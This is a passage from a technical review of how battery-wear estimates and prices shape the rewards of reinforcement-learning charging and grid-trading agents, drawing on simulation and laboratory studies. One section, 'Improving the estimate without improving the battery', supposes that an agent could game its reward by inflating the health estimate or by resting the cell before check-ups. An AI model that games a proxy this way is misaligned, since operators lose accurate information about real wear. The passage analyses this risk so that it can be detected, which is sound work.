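Their corrected method divides total revenue by total wear, so each round counts in proportion to the life it uses. It also raises the price when the battery is wearing out faster than planned and lowers it when wear is slower. The method earned 171.08. The example also supports the rule for the best multiplier, since the best price, 0.87, is 173.90 divided by 200 units. Umenberger and Rasmussen prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero over a long enough period if conditions in each round come from the same distribution. They have not yet tested the method with realistic ageing models and electricity prices.

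The simpler average probably worked in the 2024 simulation because calendar ageing caused most of the wear. Capacity loss then varies little between steps, so the two kinds of average nearly agree. Even so, the average of the weekly ratios was about 5.7 times the usual price, slightly below the best multiplier of 6. Kumtepeli and colleagues suggest that outliers caused the difference, but the later paper would also predict a difference in this direction.

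### When the usual price is too high

The usual price is too low for a battery that will earn several times its cost, and too high for one that will earn less than its cost. In *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage*, He, Kar and colleagues (2019) simulated a battery that would earn less than its cost, in a small power system with a wind farm and a thermal power plant. Spreading the battery's depreciation over 15 years gave a price of about $17 per megawatt-hour of throughput, while the best price rose from about $7 to $13 over the battery's life. At the usual price, the battery was held back for better opportunities while calendar ageing continued, and it saved the system $4.1 million, compared with $9.4 million at the best prices.

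Even the larger saving is less than the battery's depreciation, about $12 million on the paper's figures. Buying this battery would have been a poor investment, but once it is installed, the owner should still use it for trades that earn less than its depreciation.

He et al. prove that the best price for battery wear does not depend on the battery's purchase cost. In their simulation, this price rose linearly with the thermal plant's running cost. A change in fuel prices can therefore make a reward wrong even if the battery ages exactly as before.

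A single price for the battery's whole life is also a simplification. With discounting, wear on a new battery costs little because the income it destroys is many years away. As the battery ages, that income gets closer and the price rises. Capacity loss pushes the price down, because an older battery earns less. In the undiscounted simulation by Kumtepeli and colleagues, the estimated price fell with age. In a simulated ten-year project with New York electricity prices, Xu found that the cost of a full equivalent cycle could differ tenfold between a new battery and one near the end of its life.

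Holtorf and Shin avoid the circularity by working backwards from the end of a battery's life, when it is worth nothing. They first calculate what a battery with slightly more capacity could earn, then continue in small steps up to a new battery. In tests on French market data, the resulting policy earned at least 10% more than policies with a tuned constant price. The price of wear may not account for all of this gain, because one of the constant-price policies gave no value to the energy left in the battery, and the other had to return to half charge after every trading interval.

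### Errors in wear and price that cancel

The price and the estimated capacity loss enter the agent's reward only as a product, so a price that is too low by some factor has the same effect as a wear estimate that is too low by that factor, as with the scale errors in the depth-of-cycle example. An error in the price can also cancel an opposite error in the wear estimate.

Suppose the battery in the table has the usual price of €50 a point and a degradation model that predicts three times the true wear. The effective price is €150, so the agent runs one cycle a day and the owner earns €5,000 over the battery's lifetime. If an engineer then corrects the degradation model but leaves the price at €50, the agent switches to two cycles a day and lifetime earnings fall to €4,000.

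Kumtepeli and colleagues also changed the weights on cycle and calendar ageing separately. The best multiplier for calendar ageing was 10 instead of 6 when cycle ageing stayed at the usual price, and the best multiplier for cycle ageing was 16 when calendar ageing did. With one kind of wear underpriced, overpricing the other gave better results, even though the degradation model was exact.

Something similar may have affected the comparison by Xia and colleagues. Their wear price of £150,000 per megawatt-hour, taken from an earlier study, comes to £37,500 for each percentage point of capacity their battery loses. The best planner earned about seven times as much per point lost, or about 2.5 times as much with revenue discounted at 15% a year. If wear was underpriced, the straight-line planners' overestimate of wear would have offset part of that error, as well as any missing calendar ageing.

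The study did not test other prices. Its 20-year limit weakens the argument, because a higher price could have extended the useful life of the best planner's battery by little more than a year. A fairer comparison would find the best price for each degradation model separately and then compare the revenues.

A price tuned to a wrong degradation model compensates for part of that model's error, so an operator who later installs a better model has to tune the price again. Tuning corrects only errors of scale, so it cannot repair a model with the wrong curve for depth.

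## Charging controllers trained on noisy health estimates

Errors in the SoH estimate can also make the reward wrong. Yuan and colleagues simulated this problem with an agent that learns to fast-charge a car battery cell. When the agent trained on raw, noisy SoH readings, it wore the cell out faster than a conventional charger did. When a filter smoothed the readings, the cell lasted longer than the conventionally charged one.

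### The fast-charging task

The agent charges a simulated 5 Ah cell from 20% to 80% full. Every 20 seconds it sets a current between 0 and 10 amperes, based on the voltage, the SoC and the estimated SoH. The simulator then discharges the cell, rests it for an hour and starts again, until the true SoH falls to 80%. The main score is the number of full equivalent cycles the cell delivers by then. Yuan and colleagues break down the capacity loss for three cases. In these, lithium plating caused about 96% of the loss and film growth on the anode caused the rest, so the agent's task is almost entirely to limit plating.

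A commercial charger can't measure how close the anode is to plating, so the cell's voltage serves as a stand-in. The voltage limits come from simulated charges, run at different points in the cell's life, that held the anode just above the plating threshold. The voltage at which each charge reached 80% was entered in a table as the limit for the cell's SoH at that point. The limit rises as the cell ages, and a laboratory cell with a reference electrode showed the same trend. In training, the controller looks up the limit for the SoH closest to its estimate. If the estimate is outside the table's range, the controller uses the limit at the nearest end.

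The full reward consists mostly of penalties at each step. The agent loses reward for being far from the 80% target, for every volt above the looked-up limit, for high current and for abrupt changes in current. It receives a bonus for reaching the target and a larger penalty for stopping short.

A further small penalty depends on how fast the estimated SoH has recently fallen, but the agent can learn little from it about reducing wear. The penalty compares estimates from the ends of the last 15 or more charges, so it stays the same throughout a charge, whatever current the agent chooses. At the reference rate of wear it is 0.05 per step, while the penalty for a typical charging current is about 0.9. The agent also discounts future rewards so steeply that a reward 15 charges away counts for less than 0.3% of its value. Errors in the SoH estimate therefore affect the reward mainly through the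 voltage limit.

### Results with and without a filter

At each step, the simulator added a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2% to the true state of health. Some agents received this noisy reading directly. Others received a moving average, in which each new value was 98% of the previous average plus 2% of the latest reading. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation to about 0.2%.

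| Charger | Average charging time (minutes) | Full equivalent cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fixed voltage limit | 26.2 | 902 |
| Conventional, looked-up voltage limit | 24.5 | 873 |
| Planner using the highest current within the looked-up limit | 23.1 | 875 |
| Three fixed current levels | 26.9 | 1,074 |
| Agent with simple reward, no filter | 24.9 | 679 |
| Agent with simple reward, moving average | 24.8 | 1,017 |
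| Agent with full reward, moving average | 26.0 | 1,096 |
| Agent with full reward, Kalman filter | 26.0 | 1,071 |

The simple reward includes only the penalties for distance from the target and for exceeding the voltage limit, and the terms for finishing or stopping short. The two agents with this reward differ only in the filter, which added 338 cycles. The full reward added another 79. The paper's conclusion attributes the gap between 679 and 1,096 cycles to filtering, but about a fifth of it came with the change of reward.

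The charger with three fixed current levels never uses SoH. It delivers 9 amperes up to 40% charge, 7 up to 60% and 4 up to 80%. Its cell lasted only 2% fewer cycles than the best agent's, and each charge took less than a minute longer. In this simulation, a good SoH estimate improved results only slightly over a sensible fixed schedule, while a noisy one may have made them much worse.

The size of the loss is uncertain, because the table gives a single result for each agent. Yuan and colleagues trained the agent with the Kalman filter five times from different random starts and tested each version twice. The average was 1,018 cycles, 13% better than conventional charging, with a standard deviation of 92 cycles. The run in the table was 19% better. They don't report a standard deviation for the two agents with the simple reward. If those agents varied by the same amount, a gap of 338 cycles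 would be 2.6 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But another version of the agent had a standard deviation of 166 cycles, and if the simple-reward agents varied that much, the gap would be only 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference.

The study also had no agent trained on exact SoH, so it is unclear how much of the loss the filter recovered. The closest comparison is an earlier simulation by Yuan and Zou (2025), in which the reward used the exact SoH but the agent did not observe it. The cell lasted 703 cycles with that agent and 572 with conventional charging. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent*, the charging times were practically equal. The 23% gain is close to the best filtered agent's 21%, but the two studies used different conventional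 chargers and test procedures, so this is only weak evidence that filtering removes most of the harm.

### How zero-mean noise could mislead an agent

In the depth-of-cycle example, an agent that learned over many days could average out random noise in the wear cost. Here, noise in the SoH estimate first passes through a table and a penalty that applies only above a limit, so errors that average to zero in SoH may not average to zero in the reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the noise made the agent's updates inconsistent. Two more specific mechanisms are possible, but the study neither proposed nor tested them.

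Because the penalty applies only above the voltage limit, noise in that limit makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the correct limit is 4.15 volts, and errors in SoH move it up or down by 0.02 volts with equal probability. An agent that charges at exactly 4.15 volts should receive no penalty. But half the time the limit is 4.13 volts, and the agent is penalized for exceeding it by 0.02 volts. The other half of the time it receives no bonus to offset that penalty. The penalized excess therefore averages 0.01 volts, and the agent can avoid the penalty entirely only by charging at or below 4.13 volts.

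The other mechanism makes the limit too lenient for a new cell. At a true SoH of 100%, a reading of 98% raises the voltage limit, but a reading of 102% can't lower it, because the table ends at 100%. With 2% noise, the average limit is about right for a cell at 99.2% SoH. The effect mostly disappears once the cell has lost two percentage points of health. Near 80% SoH, at the other end of the table, it reverses and makes the limit too strict.

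Neither mechanism explains the short life very well. Extra caution should make the cell last longer, and the leniency is small and brief.

Noise in the agent's input may be a better explanation. An agent that adjusts its current to the estimated SoH will also respond to the estimate's random errors, which change every 20 seconds, and the simple reward doesn't penalise abrupt changes in current. If plating rises steeply with current, a fluctuating current does more damage than a steady one with the same average. This would fit the charging times, which were almost identical with and without the filter. The unfiltered agent evidently did not use a higher average current, so it must have distributed the current more harmfully, either within each charge or over the cell's life.

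The study can't separate these explanations, because the same noisy SoH entered both the agent's input and its reward. Training four agents, one for each combination of exact or noisy input and exact or noisy reward, could separate them. This would be easy in simulation, where the true SoH is available. The reward has to rely on an estimate only when an agent learns on real cells. In simulation, it can be calculated from the true SoH while the agent learns to cope with noisy readings.

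Yuan and colleagues did remove individual terms from the full reward, training three agents for each version with the Kalman filter and 2% noise.

| Reward | Full equivalent cycles (mean ± standard deviation) | Average charging time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,037 ± 96 | 26.9 |
| No voltage penalty | 1,011 ± 166 | 26.5 |
| No penalties for current and SoH decline | 913 ± 50 | 22.3 |
| No penalty for abrupt changes | 1,138 ± 93 | 28.3 |
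| No penalty for distance from the target | Never reached the target | – |

Removing the voltage penalty changed the average life by 2.5%, far less than the variation between runs. An error in the voltage limit is therefore unlikely to have shortened the average life much under the full reward. Such an error may have mattered more under the simple reward, where the voltage penalty was the only term that discouraged hard charging.

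### Consistent errors in estimated health

One of the filters in this study, a Kalman filter, introduced a systematic error. A Kalman filter combines a prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever has the lower estimated error. At 2% noise, its estimates had a root-mean-square error of 0.62 percentage points and were on average 0.58 points too high. At 5% noise, the root-mean-square error was 1.24 points and the average overestimate was 1.19 points. Nearly all the error left after filtering was therefore a consistent overestimate.

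The filter probably overestimates SoH because its estimate lags behind the true value. It models SoH as almost constant, and at 2% noise it gives each new reading a weight of only about 1 in 3,200. At roughly 80 readings per charge, the estimate lags by about 40 charges, during which the cell loses about half a percentage point of SoH. At 5% noise the weight falls to about 1 in 7,900, so the lag and the overestimate both grow. Yuan and colleagues found no delay when they compared the timing of the two series, but when a quantity falls steadily, a delayed estimate looks the same as one that is always slightly too high.

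Overestimating a cell's health in the reward makes the agent more careful, because it lowers the voltage limit, which is lowest for a healthy cell. An underestimate raises the limit and permits voltages at which a healthy cell may plate. An overestimate in the input of a trained agent can have the opposite effect. The agents with the Kalman filter learned to charge a new cell quickly and an old one slowly, so an overestimate could lead them to charge an old cell too fast.

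Over five training runs each, agents with 5% noise averaged 1,129 cycles and agents with 2% noise only 1,018. The overestimate might help to explain this odd result. A larger overestimate would give the noisier agents a stricter limit, which fits with their taking a minute longer to charge. But the difference in life is not statistically significant (p = 0.056, 95% confidence interval −4 to 226 cycles). Removing the voltage penalty had only a small effect, which also counts against this explanation.

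Yuan and colleagues tested a consistent error directly, but only on agents that had finished training. They made the SoH readings 1% too high, updated them only once per cycle, and let part of each error carry over to later cycles. Average life fell from 1,018 to 1,004 cycles for the agents trained with 2% noise, and from 1,129 to 1,117 for the others. This suggests that a small overestimate does little harm after training. But the error never entered the reward, because the agents were no longer learning. The researchers did not test an underestimate, which is the harmful direction for the reward.

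Errors in real cars can be much larger than 1%. Park and colleagues found that 371 cars with a reported SoH of at least 95% had measured relative capacities from 71% to 142%. Some of that range must come from measurement error and differences between new batteries. Still, the reported SoH missed 93% of the cars in the worst tenth by measured capacity. If the estimate stays near 100% as a battery ages, an agent that charges healthy cells quickly will keep charging that battery quickly.

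Errors that last for a battery's whole life are also harder to filter than errors that change every 20 seconds. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) compared two ways of testing SoH estimators on NASA laboratory data. One divided the data in the usual way, and the other left out all the data from one battery at a time. It found a 119% gap in performance between the two and concluded that the usual method overstates practical accuracy. An estimator that misjudges an unfamiliar battery may do so in the same direction for years.

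### Improving the estimate without improving the battery

In the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, the agent's charging did not affect the random errors. A real estimator's errors depend partly on how the battery is used, so an agent whose reward rises with estimated SoH could hack its reward by learning to charge in a way that raises the estimate without making the battery healthier. Smoothing the readings would not prevent this, because the agent would produce the same error repeatedly.

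A charging agent controls many of the signals that estimators rely on. The estimators in *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* use the length of the constant-current phase and four features of the constant-voltage phase. An agent that resets the current every 20 seconds can lengthen, shorten or eliminate these phases. *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* (2025) estimates health from whatever part of the charging curve is available and the number of full equivalent cycles. It notes that the available SoC range varies considerably with the application and the user's habits. An agent could change that range too.

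Even measured capacity can rise without any repair of the underlying wear. The anode in a lithium-ion cell is slightly larger than the cathode, and its overhanging edge can store lithium and release it later. According to *Identifying the Mechanism of Continued Growth of the Solid-Electrolyte Interphase* (2018), this should raise capacity by about 1% when a cell is stored empty. In Yuan and colleagues' reward, a one-point rise over 20 charges would turn the penalty for declining SoH into a small bonus.

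Rest can have a similar effect. *Health diagnosis and recuperation of aged Li-ion batteries with data analytics* (2023) accounts for a possible increase in capacity between the end of cycling and a later reconditioning treatment, which recovers further capacity. An agent could therefore raise its score by resting the battery before a check-up. The gain is partly real, because the operator can use the recovered capacity, but it would be a mistake to credit it as reduced wear.

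There is good evidence that a controller can affect the accuracy of an estimate, although it concerns SoC rather than health. Software often infers SoC from voltage, which works poorly where voltage barely changes as the battery charges. *Simultaneous improvement of control and estimation for battery management systems* (Ramadan, Barrera and colleagues, 2025) simulated nine batteries that together had to follow a changing target for stored energy. The controller penalized uncertainty about SoC, so it steered the batteries towards charge levels where voltage was more informative. Compared with a controller that treated its estimates as exact, it reduced the estimation error by up to 18% and the penalty for missing the target by 28%. Estimation improved with three different estimators.

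In that study, the objective included better estimates, which benefited the operator. An agent with a different reward might move a battery to charge levels where errors in the estimate increase that reward. No published study appears to show a charging agent raising estimated SoH in this way. A simulation could test this by replacing the artificial noise with a working estimator that uses only voltage, current and temperature. If estimated SoH rose relative to true SoH as training continued, the agent would be exploiting the estimator.

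### What a formal guarantee covers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025) avoid using a noisy health estimate. Their agent receives the state of charge, voltage, temperature, elapsed time and its own previous current, but not the state of health. The training reward uses the exact capacity loss from the simulator, and also favours fast charging and penalises unsafe conditions. Coppola and colleagues call this reward "merely a proxy" for what they want, and separately check that the finished controller charges the cell to 90% within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C.

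To check a controller, the researchers simulate 100,000 charges with random starting conditions, manufacturing differences and SoH between 85% and 100%. They divide SoC into 20 ranges and label each step of a charge with its range and whether voltage and temperature are within their limits. They cut each charge's sequence of labels into overlapping pieces six steps long, then examine every sequence that these pieces can form when joined. This makes the check stricter because it includes sequences that never occurred in the simulations. If any sequence breaks the requirement, they divide the starting conditions into smaller regions and train a new agent for each.

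The first agent failed. The researchers then trained eight agents, each for a different range of starting voltage and temperature, and this combined controller passed. Its 100,000 simulated charges produced only 166 distinct pieces, and 13 of those charges together contained all of them. Another random charge is therefore unlikely to contain a new piece. This guarantees, with 99.9999% confidence, that a newly sampled cell will meet the requirement with a probability of at least 99.956%. The confidence level allows for the small chance that the simulated charges were unrepresentative.

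This is a strong result for voltage, temperature and charging time, but it sets no guaranteed limit on wear. The paper's introduction promises formal guarantees on the "maximum rate of ageing", yet the verified requirement contains no condition on capacity loss, and the labels do not include it. The evidence on ageing comes from ordinary simulations, in which the controller saved up to 20 minutes compared with a conventional charger for about the same capacity loss under some starting conditions, and traded capacity loss against time under others.

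Coppola and colleagues could add capacity loss to the labels and verify a limit on it, but the guarantee would apply only to cells that age as the simulator predicts. Their ageing model includes film growth on the anode but not plating, so a controller could pass the formal check and still damage a real cell through plating. In simulations by Yuan and colleagues, which used a cell from the same LG M50 family, plating caused nearly all the capacity loss. That share may not apply here because the two models use different assumptions. The controller also uses its highest currents at low SoC, where plating is less likely.

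## Tests on real cells

Real cells also wear in ways that both the controller and the model used to evaluate it leave out. Tests on real cells are slow and rare, but a few have run long enough to check a wear estimate after an optimiser had used it to make decisions.

### A year of trading on six cells

In *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020) calculated trading schedules from a year of Belgian electricity prices and ran them on lithium-ion cells in a laboratory at 25 °C. Their equipment had room for six cells, so they tested three schedules on two cells each. Every month they paused the schedules and measured each cell's capacity by fully charging and discharging it three times. With interruptions for power cuts, recalibration and software failures, they collected 347 days of data.

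Two of the schedules came from a linear model of the kind that people without battery expertise can set up from a data sheet. It calculates wear from throughput and the highest power in each two-day planning window. Based on throughput alone, a cell would last 8,000 full equivalent cycles, but the power term cuts this to about 2,800 for this kind of trading. The model leaves out calendar ageing and any effect of the state of charge on wear. One schedule maximised revenue alone, and the other maximised revenue minus the cost of wear.

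The third schedule came from a physics-based model, which also priced wear. The model treats each electrode as a single sphere that lithium diffuses into and out of. It also tracks the cell's temperature and calculates the growth of the film on the anode. High-power charging, heat and a high state of charge all speed up this growth. The model leaves out all other kinds of damage, including lithium plating.

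Cells on the revenue-only schedule always ran at full power, which would empty them in an hour, and rested either full or empty. Those on the linear schedule with a wear cost ran at less than half that power on average and rested at 10% or 90% charge. Those on the physics-based schedule ran at about a third of full power, and slower still when they were nearly full. They often charged only partway, filled up completely only when the price gap was large enough, and almost always rested near empty.

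| Schedule | Capacity loss, predicted | Capacity loss, measured | Revenue, predicted (€ per kWh) | Revenue, measured (€ per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, revenue only | 11.87% | 14.44% | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| Linear, with wear cost | 3.44% | 2.46% | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Physics-based, with wear cost | 2.03% | 1.71% | 11.5 | 11.0 |

(Revenue is for one year, per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity.)

### The same model, wrong in both directions

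The linear model underestimated wear by 2.57 percentage points under the revenue-only schedule and overestimated it by 0.98 points under the gentler one. (These figures follow the paper's table, because its text swaps the two errors.) No single correction factor can fix both errors. Calibrating the model on the revenue-only cells would multiply its estimates by 1.22, giving a predicted loss of 4.2% for the gentler schedule, where the actual loss was 2.46%. A factor fitted to the gentler schedule would give a predicted loss of 8.5% for the revenue-only cells, which actually lost 14.44%.

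The linear model also underestimated the difference between the two schedules by 30%, and an agent's choice depends on that difference. It predicted that switching to the gentler schedule would save 8.4 points of capacity a year, but the switch saved 12.0.

The linear model leaves out calendar ageing, which probably explains much of the error. According to the ageing data that Reniers and colleagues used, a cell loses about as much capacity in 16 hours of rest at full charge as in one full cycle. The revenue-only cells often rested at full charge, and the linear model did not count the resulting capacity loss. It also did not count the capacity that the other linear cells saved by staying away from full charge.

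The revenue-only cells earned 40% less than predicted because they reached their voltage limits before they were completely full or empty, and so traded less energy than planned. They still wore out faster than predicted, which suggests that the underestimate of wear was even larger than it looks.

### More revenue with less wear

The physics-based schedule earned 17% more than the linear schedule that put a price on wear, and it caused 30% less capacity loss. It earned only 6% less than the revenue-only schedule, which wore the cells out more than eight times as fast. Most of the wear under the revenue-only schedule therefore added very little income.

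Revenue and battery life could improve together because the physics-based planner changed how the cells cycled as well as how often. Each cycle did less damage, so the planner could profit from smaller price gaps, and it ran about 620 full equivalent cycles in the year, compared with about 390 for the linear planner with a wear cost. After 386 cycles, the physics-based planner's cells had lost 0.6% of their capacity, about 75% less than the 2.5% lost by the linear planner's cells. The advantage later shrank, and the cycle lives that the paper extrapolates from the whole year, 7,290 and 3,150, imply 57% less wear per cycle.

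Reniers and colleagues conclude that pricing wear with the linear model only slows a battery's ageing and cannot increase the number of cycles it delivers, because both linear schedules caused the same loss per cycle. But they extrapolate cycle lives of 1,980 for the revenue-only cells and 3,150 for those whose schedule priced wear, which casts doubt on this conclusion. The equal loss per cycle and the different cycle lives are consistent only if the revenue-only cells aged at the same rate as the others for the first few hundred cycles and then deteriorated faster.

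The wear estimates had a large effect on the profit forecasts. The study prices lost capacity at €330 per kilowatt-hour. On that basis, the linear planner with a wear cost forecast a loss of €1.74 per kilowatt-hour of battery for the year, but the cells made a profit of €1.28. The physics-based planner forecast a profit of €4.78, and the cells made €5.39. The errors were 170% and 13% of the forecasts. The first percentage is high partly because the forecast was close to zero, but the errors in euros, about €3.00 and €0.60, still differ fivefold. It is unclear why the linear planner chose a schedule with a forecast loss, since an idle cell costs nothing in its model.

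These profits do not mean that the batteries would have paid for themselves. The physics-based cells would earn about €129 per kilowatt-hour over their extrapolated lifetime, while a battery cost roughly €330 per kilowatt-hour in 2014. The charge for wear was also €330 per kilowatt-hour of lost capacity, so a cell that loses 20% of its capacity incurs only €66 per kilowatt-hour over its whole life. Kumtepeli and colleagues proposed setting the price of wear by lifetime revenue. By that rule, each percentage point of lost capacity should have cost about €6.45 instead of €3.30, so even the best schedule may have used the cells too hard.

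### What six cells can and cannot settle

Two cells per schedule is a small sample, although the two cells in each wear-priced pair aged almost identically. A more serious limit is that the experiment used the same kind of cell, a 16 Ah Kokam cell, that had supplied the ageing data for the physics-based model. The result shows that the model could predict ageing under a new pattern of use, but not that it would work for another make of cell.

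The schedules also differed in their charge limits, not only in their wear models. Reniers and colleagues kept the linear cells with a wear cost between 10% and 90% charge, as operators often do for safety, and let the other cells use their full voltage range. Some of the 17% revenue gain must come from the extra capacity. Running the linear schedule without the limits, or the physics-based schedule with them, would have shown how much.

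The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of electricity prices in all the schedules. They also calculated the schedules in advance, so no controller had to respond to an SoH estimate during the year. The claim that the physics-based approach raises lifetime revenue by 70% depends on extending one year of ageing in a straight line until the cells have lost 20% of their capacity. This gives lifetimes of 8.2 and 11.7 years, although the cells had lost only 2.46% and 1.71% of their capacity when the test ended. Capacity loss can slow down or speed up with age, so the true lifetimes could be longer or shorter.

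The experiment gives some support to the researchers' earlier simulation, which used the physics-based model both to plan schedules and to evaluate them. In that simulation, Reniers and colleagues found that the physics-based planner earned 44% more revenue than the linear one and caused 34% less wear. On real cells, the revenue advantage was less than half as large, but the saving in wear was similar. The simulation was much less reliable on the amount of wear. For a physics-based schedule with almost the same revenue per kilowatt-hour as the one tested, it predicted a loss of 0.55%, about a third of what the real cells lost. The more accurate forecast of 2.03% presumably comes from a later calibration.

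### Constant-current tests and realistic use

Most degradation models are fitted to laboratory tests that discharge a cell at a constant current, recharge it and immediately start again. Stanford University's *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than expected* (2024) describes a test of this practice in which researchers cycled 92 commercial cells for more than two years under four types of discharge profile, ranging from constant current to profiles based on driving data. The more closely a profile resembled driving, the longer the cells lasted.

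*Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* kept the average current and the voltage window the same and varied only the shape of the discharge. Changing the shape raised the number of full equivalent cycles at the end of life by up to 38%. Relative to that longer life, a constant-current test understates life by up to 28%, less than the 38% in the article's text. The correction by Geslin and colleagues changes only the unit of the lifetime distance that constant-current tests miss, which is up to 195,000 kilometres, not miles.

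A wear formula based on throughput, depth and average current would assign the same wear to all of these profiles. If an engineer fitted it to the constant-current cells, it would penalize an agent too heavily for uneven use. It would also give the agent no reason to prefer one discharge shape to another, even though shape affected life by more than a third. In the Stanford tests, short, sharp accelerations were associated with slower ageing, although the researchers had expected peaks in current to do harm.

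Rapid testing can cause a second bias, in the opposite direction. Stanford University reports that time causes more ageing than cycling in cars used mainly for commuting and errands, while cycling matters more in buses and delivery vans. A cell cycled without breaks has little time to age between cycles. A model fitted only to such tests could therefore penalize battery use too much and idle time too little, and an agent trained on it would tend to leave the battery idle.

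It is uncertain how far the 38% applies to grid batteries, because the researchers used one commercial cell type and profiles meant for cars. In the trading experiment, the electricity price was fixed within each hour and the revenue-only cells ran at constant power for that hour, which is closer to the standard laboratory test than to driving. A battery that follows a frequency regulation signal has a much more uneven load.

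Other comparisons of laboratory and real use are harder to interpret. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* reports capacity at the ninth check-up for the driving profile but at the fifteenth for standard cycling. The middle 80% of the cars covered between 91 and 198 kilometres a day.

Standard tests can still produce a useful model. Reniers and colleagues fitted their physics-based model to conventional ageing data, including cycling tests at 45 °C. Its forecast for a year of irregular trading at 25 °C was off by only 0.32 percentage points. The linear model, fitted to the same data, was off by three to eight times as much, so the form of the model evidently mattered as well as the test data.

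### Charging protocols chosen by an early-life predictor

Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, searched for charging protocols that maximised a learned estimate of battery life, then tested the best-scoring ones by running cells to failure. They wanted to charge small lithium iron phosphate cells from empty to 80% in ten minutes while getting as many cycles as possible before capacity fell to 80%. Each of the 224 protocols they considered had four current steps, one for every 20 percentage points of charge.

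A cell takes about 40 days to fail under such fast charging. Testing every protocol on three cells would have taken about 560 days, even with 48 cells running at once. So Attia and colleagues ran each cell for only 100 cycles, or about four days, and predicted its life from the results. The predictor is a linear formula fitted to data from 41 cells that had already been run to failure. Its inputs describe the cell's capacity and how the discharge voltage curve changed between the 10th and 100th cycles.

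After each round, an optimiser updated its estimates of battery life for all 224 protocols, using results from similar protocols to estimate the untested ones. It then chose the next 48 protocols by estimated life plus a margin for uncertainty, so the selection included both promising protocols and those whose lives were still uncertain. The four rounds took 16 days, gave usable results from 185 cells and left 117 protocols untested.

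The researchers then ran five cells to failure under each of nine protocols: the optimiser's top three, four adapted from earlier publications and patents, and two chosen to widen the range. The table combines these results with the optimiser's final estimates, which Attia and colleagues list in their supplement. It gives currents as multiples of the current that would fully charge the cell in one hour.

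| Currents in the four steps | Estimated rank of 224 | Estimated life (cycles) | Measured life (cycles) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 5.2, 5.2, 4.2 | 1 | 1,185 | 890 | 295 |
| 5.2, 5.2, 4.8, 4.2 | 2 | 1,183 | 912 | 271 |
| 4.4, 5.6, 5.2, 4.3 | 3 | 1,174 | 884 | 290 |
| 3.6, 6.0, 5.6, 4.8 | 38 | 1,103 | 755 | 348 |
| 6.0, 5.6, 4.4, 3.8 | 99 | 954 | 880 | 74 |
| 7.0, 4.8, 4.8, 3.7 | 154 | 876 | 870 | 6 |
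| 8.0, 4.4, 4.4, 3.9 | 182 | 818 | 702 | 116 |
| 8.0, 6.0, 4.8, 3.0 | 208 | 775 | 584 | 191 |
| 8.0, 7.0, 5.2, 2.7 | 224 | 648 | 496 | 152 |

The learned proxy led to good choices. Its estimates put 33 of the 36 possible pairs of protocols in the right order, and the top three protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, 23% longer than the four adapted from earlier work. But the estimated gain was 32%, and the estimates overstated the top three's advantage over some other protocols by far more. The protocol ranked 154th, for example, was estimated to last about 300 cycles fewer than the top three but lasted only 25 fewer.

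On average, the optimiser overestimated the life of its top three by 285 cycles and that of the other six by 148. Choosing the highest estimates tends to select ones that are too high, although a predictor that is less accurate for long-lived cells would produce the same pattern.

Some of the error was common to all nine protocols. Attia and colleagues applied the predictor to the first 100 cycles of the cells they later ran to failure, and its predictions were 145 cycles too high on average. Subtracting 145 cycles from each prediction reduced the root-mean-square error from 173 cycles to 96 and left the ranking unchanged, so this part of the error did not affect the choice of protocol. The researchers attribute it to longer storage, which had lowered the cells' starting capacity and, they argue, raised the predictions. That explanation is doubtful, because a lower starting capacity shortens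 the predicted life in the formula as printed.

Several features of the experiment probably kept the proxy from failing badly. The optimiser could choose only among 224 similar protocols, and it retested many of the promising ones. More importantly, the predictor used measurements from real cells that had already gone through 100 cycles of the protocol, so unusual damage could show up in the data. A wear formula that calculates damage from current and charge alone doesn't use measurements that could reveal such damage.

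The best protocols used a nearly constant current, although engineers often recommend lowering the current as a cell fills to avoid lithium plating. Of the 75 protocols with the highest estimated lives, only ten never raised the current from one step to the next. Attia and colleagues suspect that heat, which speeds up film growth, did more damage than plating in these cells. If so, a reward that penalised only the risk of plating would have favoured the wrong protocols.

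Plating may still have played a part. The protocol ranked 38th starts at a low current but has the highest final current of the nine, applied when the cell is fullest and plating is most likely. Its squared currents, a rough measure of heating, add up to less than those of the protocol that lasted 870 cycles, yet it lasted only 755. The balance between the two mechanisms will differ in other cells and at other temperatures, so neither rule is safe to build into a reward without testing it first.

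The later study *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning* (Zhang, Han and Xiong, 2023) directly optimises a measured feature closely related to battery life, which saves the work of training a predictor. The feature is still a proxy, and its relation to battery life has to hold for the protocols that the optimiser selects.

### Learned controllers without long trials

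Attia and colleagues optimised fixed protocols, not an agent that adjusts its actions as the battery ages. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that ran a learned controller on real cells for years and measured the wear.

Recent studies that report wear tend to rely on simulation. *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach for Degradation-Aware Long-Term Charging Optimization in Batteries* (2025) compares three ways of charging over 100 cycles, apparently on simulated cells. Capacity loss was 8.54% for an agent with an estimate of lost electrode material, 9.61% for conventional charging, and 10.34% for an agent without the estimate. As in the simulations by Yuan and colleagues, an agent with poor information about ageing did worse than a conventional charger. *Model-Agnostic Energy Throughput Control for Range and Lifetime Extension of Electric Vehicles* (2026)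 controls each of a car's cells according to its charge and health. It takes its discharge current from a real driving test but calculates the gain in battery life with an ageing simulation.

Field trials would be difficult because the differences are small. In the year-long trading experiment, the two schedules that priced wear differed by 0.75 percentage points of capacity a year. On a single battery in the field, that difference would take roughly seven to nine years to grow as large as the variation Park and colleagues found between repeated readings of the same car. An operator would need many batteries under each policy, or regular full capacity tests.

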